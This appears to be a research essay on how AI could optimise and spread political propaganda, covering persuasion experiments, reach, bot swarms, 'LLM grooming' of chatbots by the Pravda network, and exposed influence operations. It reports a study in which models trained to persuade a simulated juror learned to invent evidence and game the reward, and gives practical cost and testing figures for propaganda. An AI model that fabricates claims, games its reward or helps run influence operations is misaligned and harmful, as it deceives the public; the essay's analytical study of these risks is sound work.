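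Repeating the loop makes the overestimate harder to correct. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examined loops that keep the best of several proposed changes and then try to improve on it. A statistical correction removed too much of the reported gain on one task and too little on two others, where errors in the current winner's score had built up because the same test items were used repeatedly.

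Simulated people also tend to overreact in general, which adds to the winner's curse. Bang and colleagues compared real and simulated responses to news-style frames on crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. The frames moved real people by 0.10 standard deviations on the topic in question. They moved ordinary demographic personas, played by one of the models, by 0.64, although the pattern of the personas' responses correlated with the real one at 0.85.

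### Messages that work only on the simulation

The formula also holds only if the straight line continues at the extremes, so that a very high score always indicates a somewhat better message. Suppose instead that one message in a thousand contains a quirk that earns it a top score from simulated people but has no effect on real ones. A batch of 100 would have about a 10 per cent chance of containing such a message, which would lower the winner's expected effect from 2.8 points to about 2.5. A batch of 10,000 would contain about ten. One of them would almost certainly win, so the larger search would do worse than the smaller one, with an expected effect near zero.

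Training the writer is an even more intensive search for such quirks. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in cases heard between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger model played a juror who began with a 10 per cent belief in conviction. The juror reported a new figure after each of three exchanges, and the prosecutor's reward was essentially the total increase.

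Before training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B raised the juror's belief by 37 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the model raised it by 86 points, leaving the juror about 96 per cent convinced on average. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. In the case of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a prosecutor model wrote, with no basis in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

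The models also learned to write lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". An invented fact might well fool a real juror, but that line probably wouldn't persuade one, because only the simulated jurors were told to update their beliefs. Wei and colleagues tested no human jurors, so we don't know how much of the gain would carry over to them. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger increases in belief, and the best results came from guiding the models toward such methods while penalising dishonest ones. An operator who wants accurate propaganda can therefore get some of the gain without inventing facts.

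Gains from lighter training may carry over better from simulated people to real ones. In El and Zou's small test of product descriptions, real people preferred the trained model's text about as often as simulated people did.

### How much do real political messages differ?

If every message worked equally well, even a perfect simulator would add nothing. The best evidence on how much real messages differ comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024). It draws on every relevant experiment that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements, for a total of 146 experiments, 617 video advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. Campaigns had no say in which results the researchers analysed, so they could not hide their failures.

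Respondents watched either an advertisement for the Democratic side or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Hewitt and colleagues separated the true differences among advertisements from sampling noise. The first two columns of numbers below are their estimates, in percentage points. The last two come from applying the selection formula to those estimates, assuming a campaign chose from 100 such advertisements by simulated score.

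| Elections | Average effect (μ) | True spread (σ) | Best of 100 at r = 0.3 | Best of 100 at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.27 | 1.42 | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.18 | 0.47 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Optimisation adds most in the 2018 races, where both the average effect and the spread were largest. In the presidential race, even a very good simulator would add only about 0.7 points to an advertisement's immediate effect. The spread for the other 2020 races could be anywhere from 0 to 0.85. AI drafts may vary more than these advertisements did, because campaigns had paid to produce only the ideas they liked.

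Rules about what makes a good advertisement were little help in finding the best ones. Assistants coded features such as tone, emotion, type of speaker and pushiness. Only one of 39 comparisons gave consistent, statistically significant results in every set of elections that tested it. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more, though they did not reliably win more votes. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main features together explained at most 39 per cent of the variation in effects on votes, and in one set of elections they explained none. A language model that has learned such rules from past campaigns may therefore be a poor guide to what will work in the next one.

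### What a small test on real people adds

Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at about $2.50 per participant, so an operator can afford to test a shortlist. In the earlier illustrative example, with 100 messages and a simulator whose scores correlate with true effects at r = 0.3, the ten highest-scoring messages have an average true effect of about 2.5 points. Because the simulator is weak, their true effects still have a spread of almost one point, so testing them can identify the more effective ones.

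Suppose 200 real people see each finalist, and their answers have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale. The error in each message's average is then about 2.1 points (30/√200), and the test results correlate with the true effects at about 0.41. Using the formula a second time, with ten candidates, gives

*2.5 + 0.41 × 0.95 × 1.54 ≈ 3.1 points*

This $5,000 test does about as well as having the simulator choose from 10,000 drafts. Testing each finalist on 1,000 people costs $25,000 and raises the result to about 3.6 points. To match that, the simulator alone would have to choose from more than five million drafts. Testing on real people also exposes messages that work only on simulated people. If the simulator were already at r = 0.8, the test would add much less, because the finalists would be more alike.

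Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign, assuming that each advertisement costs $15,000 to make and that untested advertising wins one vote per $200. The best strategy was to spend 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget on testing. For a campaign with $1 million, this added 1,581 votes, increasing the number won through advertising by about a third. For a campaign with $5 million, it added 15,197, an increase of about 60 per cent. The larger campaign can afford better tests and shows the winning advertisement to more people, so testing increases the advantage of having more money. A government with its own television channels would have an even greater advantage.

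These gains depend on the assumption that an advertisement twice as effective in a survey is also twice as effective in ordinary life, which nobody has properly tested. The absolute effects certainly shrink outside surveys. The study's appendix, as corrected in the errata, estimates that survey effects are about 100 times as large as field effects.

### Bigger models, better prompts and reward models

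The best evidence on optimising conversations comes from the 2025 *Levers* experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. They varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it was given about the participant.

| Change | Added persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
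| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model picks each reply, openly available models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their later training. A developer's choices at that stage can therefore matter more than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which would add 3.19 points according to the researchers' trend. The trend was unclear among commercial models, whose developers all train them differently.

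The reward model is much like the official's selection software, but it was trained on 56,283 conversations with real people rather than on simulated reactions. At each turn the AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. An operator with such data doesn't need a leading company's model, so they can avoid its safeguards.

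The commercial models gained less, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the models' replies may have been too similar (a small σ in the formula) for the choice among them to matter much. A propagandist who asks one polished model for 10,000 versions of a message may have the same problem. The reward model could probably do better if it chose among replies written under different instructions, which it did not do in these experiments.

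Asking a model for facts and evidence does not always make it more persuasive. In 2026, Chen and colleagues gave newer models exactly the same instruction and found no overall improvement. Support for lower tuition for undocumented immigrants rose by 19.6 points with the instruction and by 21.0 with a plain request to persuade. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect, averaged over two issues, from 17.1 points to 12.7, while the other three models gained slightly. A prompt that worked best on an older model may make a newer one less persuasive, so an operator has to test again after each change of model.

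Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive an AI would be with the best combination of everything they tried. They used one part of their data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive and another part to measure the effect, which reduced the risk of overestimating it by selecting conversations that did well by chance. The 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Full optimisation added about two-thirds to an effect that was already large. These figures all measure changes in opinion, and in their petition experiments Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that the approaches that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures.

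Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. In the most persuasive conversations, 29.7 per cent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 per cent on average. When the newer GPT-4o had to focus on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78 to 62 per cent. But the false claims don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. A model that makes as many claims as it can will probably get more of them wrong. An operator with a fact-checker might remove the errors without making the message much less persuasive.

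### Does it help to tailor the message to each person?

There is only weak evidence that personalisation, often the most feared part of AI propaganda, adds much to its persuasiveness. The main supporting result comes from an experiment by Salvi and others with 900 participants. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale demonstration that language models out-persuade people when the models can personalise. When GPT-4 had personal information, it succeeded 64.4 per cent of the time, and its odds of persuasion were 81.2 per cent higher than those of human persuaders without such information.

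These two findings are probably the same result expressed in two ways, because raising even odds (a 50 per cent chance of winning) by 81.2 per cent gives a 64.4 per cent chance. The comparison also can't show how much personal information contributed, because the winner was an AI with that information and the loser was a human without it.

Other studies have found mixed results. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) cites work by Simchon and colleagues in which AI-written political advertisements matched to people's personalities were only slightly more persuasive than general ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes some positive results, but also large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong general prompt.

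The *Levers* experiments are the strongest test because they compare the same AI with and without personal information. *Levers* tested giving the model each participant's initial opinion and reasons, training models on conversations that also included facts such as age and party, and using a reward model to choose replies based on all of this information. The average gain was 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than a point.

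One reason may be that a conversation is already personal. A participant who worries about the treaty's cost will soon say so, and the AI can respond without any prior information about them. A post or advertisement can't adapt, so personal information might matter more there. But the operator would have to predict which message suits which person, and simulated audiences seem worse at this than at predicting average effects.

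In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects influence operations to rely on large volumes of plausible, evidence-heavy argument, and concludes that AI's power does not come from psychological profiling. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that he overestimates the value of instructions to use evidence, but the case against profiling looks sound. The official could probably give everyone in the neighbouring country the same well-tested argument against its treaty and lose little persuasive effect.

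## Can AI propaganda reach enough people to matter?

Even a well-tested argument does nothing to people who never come across it. Political scientists often divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, following a 1992 book by John Zaller. Most experiments measure only acceptance, but across a whole population both steps count:

*change in public opinion = share of the public that receives the message × average effect on those people*

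If 1 per cent of people in the neighbouring country talk to a chatbot that moves their opinions by 13 points, national opinion moves by 0.13 points. A television advertisement that moves viewers by half a point would move national opinion by 0.45 points, more than three times as much, if 90 per cent of the country saw it.

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that a message's total effect usually depends mostly on its reach. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In the earlier illustration of message selection, using a very good simulator to choose the best of 10,000 drafts raised the effect from 2 points to 5.1, but showing the average draft to three times as many people would have a larger total effect.

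### The price of a conversation

In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both steps. They first ran two experiments with 10,417 people in total. One was the tuition experiment with the teacher's three-minute video. The other used 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues: tuition for undocumented immigrants, which toilets transgender people may use, and the minimum wage. On the minimum wage, both the advertisement and the chatbot argued against an increase. The advertisements and the chatbots won over almost exactly the same share of people, though the advertisements did slightly better on the full five-point scale.

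To estimate the cost, Chen and colleagues assumed that either method has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on people who pay full attention, roughly what remained in the tuition experiment after five weeks. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in a survey would remain when an advertisement ran on YouTube, where viewers can't skip some advertisements but can ignore them. The guesses ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. The researchers used the lowest, which leaves an effect of 0.05 points, or one person persuaded per 2,000 views. At $50 per 1,000 views, persuading one person costs $100.

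Researchers recruited people in three ways to find the price of a chatbot conversation. If a conversation has a persuasive effect of 5 percentage points, it takes 20 conversations on average to persuade one person.

| How people were recruited | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
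| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues assume that advertisements keep 1 per cent of the effect measured in surveys, while chatbots keep all of it. If advertisements kept 14 per cent, the median expert's estimate, they would cost about $7 per person persuaded. If chatbots also kept only 14 per cent, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person persuaded. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated what chatbots achieve, since the people who came through Meta chatted differently from the paid survey participants. They also count each persuaded person as a vote, although the experiments measured opinions on policies.

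Their evidence on scale is more solid. Less than 1 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement offering a reward (73 of 8,253) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If 130 million American adults saw it and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would have a conversation and 57,000 would change their minds, or 0.04 per cent of the audience. The true share may be lower, because a university placed the advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American members, so recruiting all of them would persuade only 5,500 people.

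The finding that chatbots and advertisements are equally persuasive no longer holds for newer models. In 2026, Chen and colleagues measured a 20.3-point effect on the tuition issue. If the same share of that effect lasted, the cost of persuading someone by chatbot would fall to between $31 and $47. But the new study did not test recruitment again, and even a more persuasive chatbot can only persuade people who are willing to talk to it.

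People seem no less willing to talk to a political chatbot than to a human campaigner. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being approached by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Their stated willingness to take part was slightly below the middle of a seven-point scale, whether the campaign used a person or an AI. They found the AI approach less acceptable, though, and rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. A political party that uses AI openly would suffer that loss of reputation, but an operator behind fake accounts would suffer it only if exposed. Answers about an imagined conversation are also weak evidence of what people would do, as the response to the Meta advertisement suggests.

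### What real campaigns have achieved

Field experiments, in which campaigns contact randomly chosen voters, give little reason to expect large effects. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 such studies with nine of their own, run with Working America, which canvasses door to door. Their best estimate is that letters, phone calls and visits have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. They guess the same is true of television and online advertising, but with less evidence.

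They attribute this to what voters already know. Most people vote based on a candidate's party, and by election day they have heard the main arguments from the news. Rival campaigns can't have produced this result by cancelling each other out, because opponents didn't know which voters were in the control group.

Campaign persuasion worked in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. It also worked in general elections when campaigns contacted voters months ahead, but that effect faded before people voted. Campaigns in a few races ran experiments early on and found voters who stayed persuadable until the end. In a short summary of this work, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that such testing won Working America 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state than targeting by polls and intuition would have.

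The exceptions matter for the defence treaty because a referendum on it would resemble a ballot measure more than a contest between two familiar parties. Zero is therefore probably too low a forecast. But if the country's main parties took opposite sides, most voters could follow their party again.

The best study of a covert online campaign looks at Russia's posts on Twitter before the 2016 American election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, matched the survey answers of 1,496 users with the posts that had appeared in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feed over eight months, but 10 per cent of users accounted for 98 per cent of the exposure. In the last of those months, the median user's feed contained no Russian posts, and the average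 user's contained about four a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

The posts also went mostly to people who needed no persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in opinion or voting. Their central estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Donald Trump, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together decided the election, by less than 0.8 points each, so the study can't quite rule out an effect large enough to have changed the result.

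The study was observational, so something else could have hidden a real effect. It covers one platform, and people may not have read every post in their feeds. It also didn't measure whether Russian posts got committed Republicans to attend a rally or a protest, where the skewed audience would have helped. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign can succeed through the domestic reaction to it, for example if people lose faith in an election because they hear that foreigners interfered.

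### Can a swarm manufacture agreement?

Those who fear AI swarms reply that this evidence concerns the wrong kind of campaign. Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms can fake a consensus, harass critics into silence and plant material for AI models to learn from. An experiment that shows one person one message would miss all of these effects. Schroeder and colleagues call these routes to harm conditional, and in an earlier version of their paper they concede that field experiments find modest attitude shifts, if any.

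People sensibly give more weight to an opinion that several others seem to have reached on their own, and a synthetic consensus exploits this. Suppose each of five people has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether a treaty would make war more likely. If all five agree independently, and either answer was equally likely to begin with, the chance that they are right is about 88 per cent. If one equally reliable program wrote all five opinions, the chance is still 60 per cent. A swarm of AI-run accounts can make the second case look like the first by posing as a nurse, a miner and a student who make the same point in communities that seldom agree, while other accounts like and repeat it.

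There is little direct evidence of how well this works. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, cite earlier research suggesting that robots can make people conform, and that bots that influence each person only weakly may spread a message further because they don't annoy anyone. Their own experiment, on Reddit, found less influence. Two accounts, one apparently human and the other openly a bot, gave users small awards, along with a compliment or a note that they had won a lottery. Across 2,442 cases, including a control group, the awards did not make people post more. The bot's lottery awards seemed to make them post slightly less, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons.

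A single award from a labelled bot differs greatly from a swarm that argues with people for months, and the experiment did not try to change anyone's opinion. Oda and colleagues warn that users may be less resistant to schemes that simulate conversation. Recipients were also more likely to reply privately to the account that seemed human, which suggests a disguise helps start conversations.

A fake consensus also has to be seen. A swarm has an advantage over a single message here because fake likes and replies can push a post up a platform's rankings. Ordinary users can spread it further. By election day in 2016, 75 to 80 per cent of the exposure in Eady and colleagues' study came through reposts by accounts that people already followed, yet the audience remained small and partisan. In Orlando and colleagues' simulated network, better coordination also led to more sharing but not a more diverse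 audience. AI could help a swarm write for people outside its usual audience, but nobody has shown that this is enough to reach them.

Propaganda can reach outsiders by entertaining them. In an essay summarised in Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), the propaganda researcher Renée DiResta argues that AI propaganda is often made simply to spread, and presents war through memes, games and parody. People may share such material because it is funny or shocking, whether or not they believe it. Ten million people could watch a cartoon about the treaty without changing their view of it, so under the formula at the start of this section, more reach doesn't guarantee more influence.

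Swarms could also make it harder to reach people. Schroeder and colleagues expect that if AI posts flood social media, users and ranking systems may rely more on celebrities, verified accounts and established news outlets. An unknown miner with 200 followers, real or fake, would then have a smaller audience than before, so a swarm's operator might do better to pay a celebrity.

Harassment largely avoids the problem of reach because the targets are few and can be messaged directly. A thousand accounts sending five messages each could send one election official 5,000 differently worded messages a day. If the official resigns, the campaign has succeeded without persuading the public of anything. This makes harassment one of the more plausible uses of a swarm, but Schroeder and colleagues cite no study of how often AI-run harassment drives people out of public life. Filters can block much of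 the abuse, and targets can leave the platform, though if the target is a journalist or politician, that may be what the harasser wants.

### Propaganda that reaches people through chatbots

General-purpose chatbots already have the audience that the Meta advertisements failed to attract. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A propagandist can try to influence the chatbots' answers from outside by publishing material for them to pick up.

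This tactic is called LLM grooming, after large language models. Planted text can get into a model's training data and may affect its answers long afterwards, or a chatbot can find the text when it searches the web. The usual example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly repackage material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed the network from their training data, puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles.

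Schroeder and colleagues infer that the sites are meant for machines, because the sites have few human visitors, are awkward to read and carry the same articles across hundreds of domains. The researchers who coined the term are more careful, writing of a "potential intent" to make chatbots repeat propaganda in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Even a clear intent would not show that the tactic works.

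Three audits of chatbots' answers seem to disagree about this. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* breaks down the results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each, from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked chatbots 300 questions in five languages.

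| Audit | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Repeated the false claim | 33.5% |
| NewsGuard | Identified it as disinformation | 48.2% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD | Included material attributed to the Russian state | 18% |

The audits asked different questions and counted different things. ISD included state media and other sources well beyond the Pravda network. An answer can also cite a source to reject it. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, for not publishing all of them, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. In their own audit, only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. But 13 questions asked on one day are a small sample, and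 the results varied by product. Google's Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers, while Microsoft's Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda sites.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. The chatbots cited Pravda sites almost entirely in answers to very specific questions, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They had better material to draw on for false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. Riddle, a website about Russian affairs, argues that this is compatible with NewsGuard's results, since propaganda has the least competition on obscure questions.

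A data void doesn't rule out manipulation, however, because a propagandist can look for one and fill it. An obscure clause in the defence treaty would suit the official well, because few reliable pages discuss it and people are easiest to persuade about things they have never considered. But hardly anyone asks a chatbot about it. Once the clause becomes controversial, many more people will ask, but journalists and the treaty's supporters will also start writing about it. The official's best opportunity is the short time after the public becomes interested and before good explanations appear.

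The phrasing of a question also affects which sources appear in the answer. In ISD's audit, answers to nearly a quarter of the questions designed to elicit pro-Russian views included material attributed to the Russian state, compared with just over 10 per cent for neutral questions. People who already lean toward the Kremlin's view may therefore see more of its sources, much as the Russian posts of 2016 mostly reached strong Republicans. None of the three audits measured how many real users ask such questions or whether the answers change their minds.

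Whoever controls a chatbot has a much easier task than someone planting articles for it to find, because the controller can slant answers on every subject, including popular ones. If 30 per cent of a country's adults asked a chatbot about the treaty, and a slight slant moved them by 2 points on average, national opinion would shift by 0.6 points. That is nearly five times the shift from the chatbot that moves its users by 13 points but reaches only 1 per cent of people. These figures are illustrative, since no study has measured the effect of a slanted chatbot on a whole country. Users who noticed the slant would probably trust the chatbot less, as the experiment on perceived political bias suggests.

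*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale. But it lists state control over AI development among the areas where AI's political effects are likely to be greatest, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the models themselves.

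## What have real influence operations done with AI?

Influence operations have mostly used AI to save work. It translates their posts, polishes their articles, writes their comments and swaps faces in their videos. Most of the operations that investigators have exposed reached few people, and there is no good evidence that any of them persuaded many people.

The fullest public record comes from OpenAI, which bans propagandists who use ChatGPT and publishes what it learned from their accounts. In its first report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI concluded that its services had not significantly enlarged the audiences of the operations it had caught. By October 2026 it had exposed 30 covert operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI has a commercial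 interest in finding little harm, but its investigators can see what the operators typed, which outside researchers can almost never see.

### How investigators rate an operation

OpenAI grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Ben Nimmo, now OpenAI's principal investigator, set out the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (2020) while working at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks.

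| Category | How far the operation's material has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media carry it |
| 5 | Prominent people, such as politicians, comment on it or pass it on |
| 6 | It brings about a policy response, or it contains a call to violence |

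Investigators can apply the Breakout Scale within days, using only publicly visible evidence. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains that they can rate an operation without measuring any change in its targets' behaviour. An operation that gets a politician talking can therefore reach Category 5 without persuading anybody.

The categories don't measure the size of an audience either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gave a 3 to a network whose main Telegram channel had 1.4 million subscribers, and a 4 to an operation whose Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, because African news sites had published that operation's articles. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts the scale for operations that try to go viral but finds it limited for others. A campaign that frightened one election official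 into resigning could fully achieve its aim and still be in Category 1.

### A research centre with real employees

In *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), OpenAI gave its first rating of 5 to a Russian operation it calls Dark Clark. The operators used an invented woman named Mia Clark to run a front organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center. The centre's public work was on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). It hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The centre produced more than 60 articles, many of them original research, according to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*.

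The operation's biggest success was a hoax in Peru that had little to do with the centre. By their own account, the operators set up a fake email address for an education authority in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, who led a Ukrainian independence movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet then reported that one school had held such an event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

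None of this needed a language model, and a Soviet officer could have done the same in 1975 with a typewriter and forged letterhead. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. They may have used other companies' models for that, which OpenAI would not have seen. Bot Mutiny quotes OpenAI's judgement that the October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

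AI seems to have mattered more in the operation's fake recordings. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, which came out in Bolivia during anti-government protests, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this. The denial is good evidence that the rumour worried officials, but it doesn't show how many protesters heard the clip or acted on it.

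Nobody measured whether Peruvians or Poles thought worse of Ukraine afterwards, and the Polish politician probably disliked Bandera already. The operators' reports are not reliable evidence of an effect, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for even if they had no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

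Russia's other recent front organisation, the International Burke Institute, was cheaper. In August 2026, OpenAI exposed accounts promoting the institute, whose website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* examined 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The operators found it easier to copy articles than to generate them, even though AI can write them for almost nothing.

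### Journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation in the October report relied on AI much more. Its operators invented seven journalists, supposedly from Western countries. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write the emails pitching them to editors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets ran almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and that the pace picked up after the war between the two countries began in 2026. OpenAI thinks a commercial firm may have run the campaign for a client, but could not identify the firm.

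The outlets were small or medium-sized, and some did little to screen what they published. One persona posted in the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review. A stronger example is the Middle East Monitor, based in Britain, which published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to an NBC News count cited by WXXI News.

OpenAI rated the articles 4, but it gave only a 2 to the batches of social media comments that the same operators had ChatGPT write. The comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. The comparison is fairly clean because the same people used the same model to write about the same war. The articles spread further because editors already had readers and the fake accounts had hardly any. OpenAI sees the same pattern across the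 30 operations it covers. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

Darren Linvill, who studies foreign propaganda at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut here, because a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. AI has therefore changed who can do this kind of work. Its effect on readers is unknown. Johnson notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions, and no one has published a count of their readers.

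Editors in Africa fell for a similar trick. The Category 4 operation in OpenAI's February 2026 report, which praised Russia and attacked Ukraine and the West, published articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly held a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found more than 50 articles under that name and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. One photograph used for Godsin also appears on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. The operator told ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and to avoid long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI. A Ghanaian site published one article even though someone had garbled the text by removing the dashes.

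### One prompt, six accounts

The best evidence on what makes a post spread comes from an accident described in the same report. Accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, used ChatGPT to produce posts in several languages. A user once generated seven English tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts.

| | Most-viewed tweet | Least-viewed tweet |
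|---|---|---|
| Views | over 150,000 | 57 |
| Followers of the account | over 600,000 | 827 |
| Views per 100 followers | about 25 | about 7 |

The first tweet got about 2,600 times as many views as the second, but its account also had about 725 times as many followers, which can account for most of the gap. The remaining factor of about 3.6 could reflect better wording, but it could just as easily come from X's ranking system or from whoever reposted the tweet. OpenAI also concludes that the size of the account probably mattered more than the AI-written text.

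Six tweets are a tiny sample, and they weren't randomly assigned to accounts, but the case is consistent with the argument that exposure matters more than persuasiveness. An official who had a thousand well-tested messages about the treaty but only 827 followers would do better to spend money on a bigger account.

Rybar's people seem to have understood this. One user had ChatGPT translate a list of client services, including a network of amplifiers and paid articles in French-language media. Another proposal described what looked like an election interference team in Africa, with local agents and large events. The most ambitious project had an annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these sales pitches and no mainstream outlet amplifying the network's posts, so it put the operation at the top of Category 3.

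### Fake accusations before the 2026 midterms

Storm-1516 is researchers' name for a Russian operation that stages fake videos and pays or persuades popular accounts to spread them. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, it released two videos in which a supposed former student baselessly accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual assault. Steinfeld reports in *US-Midterms* that Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence and cited unnatural facial movements and mismatches between picture and sound as signs of fakery.

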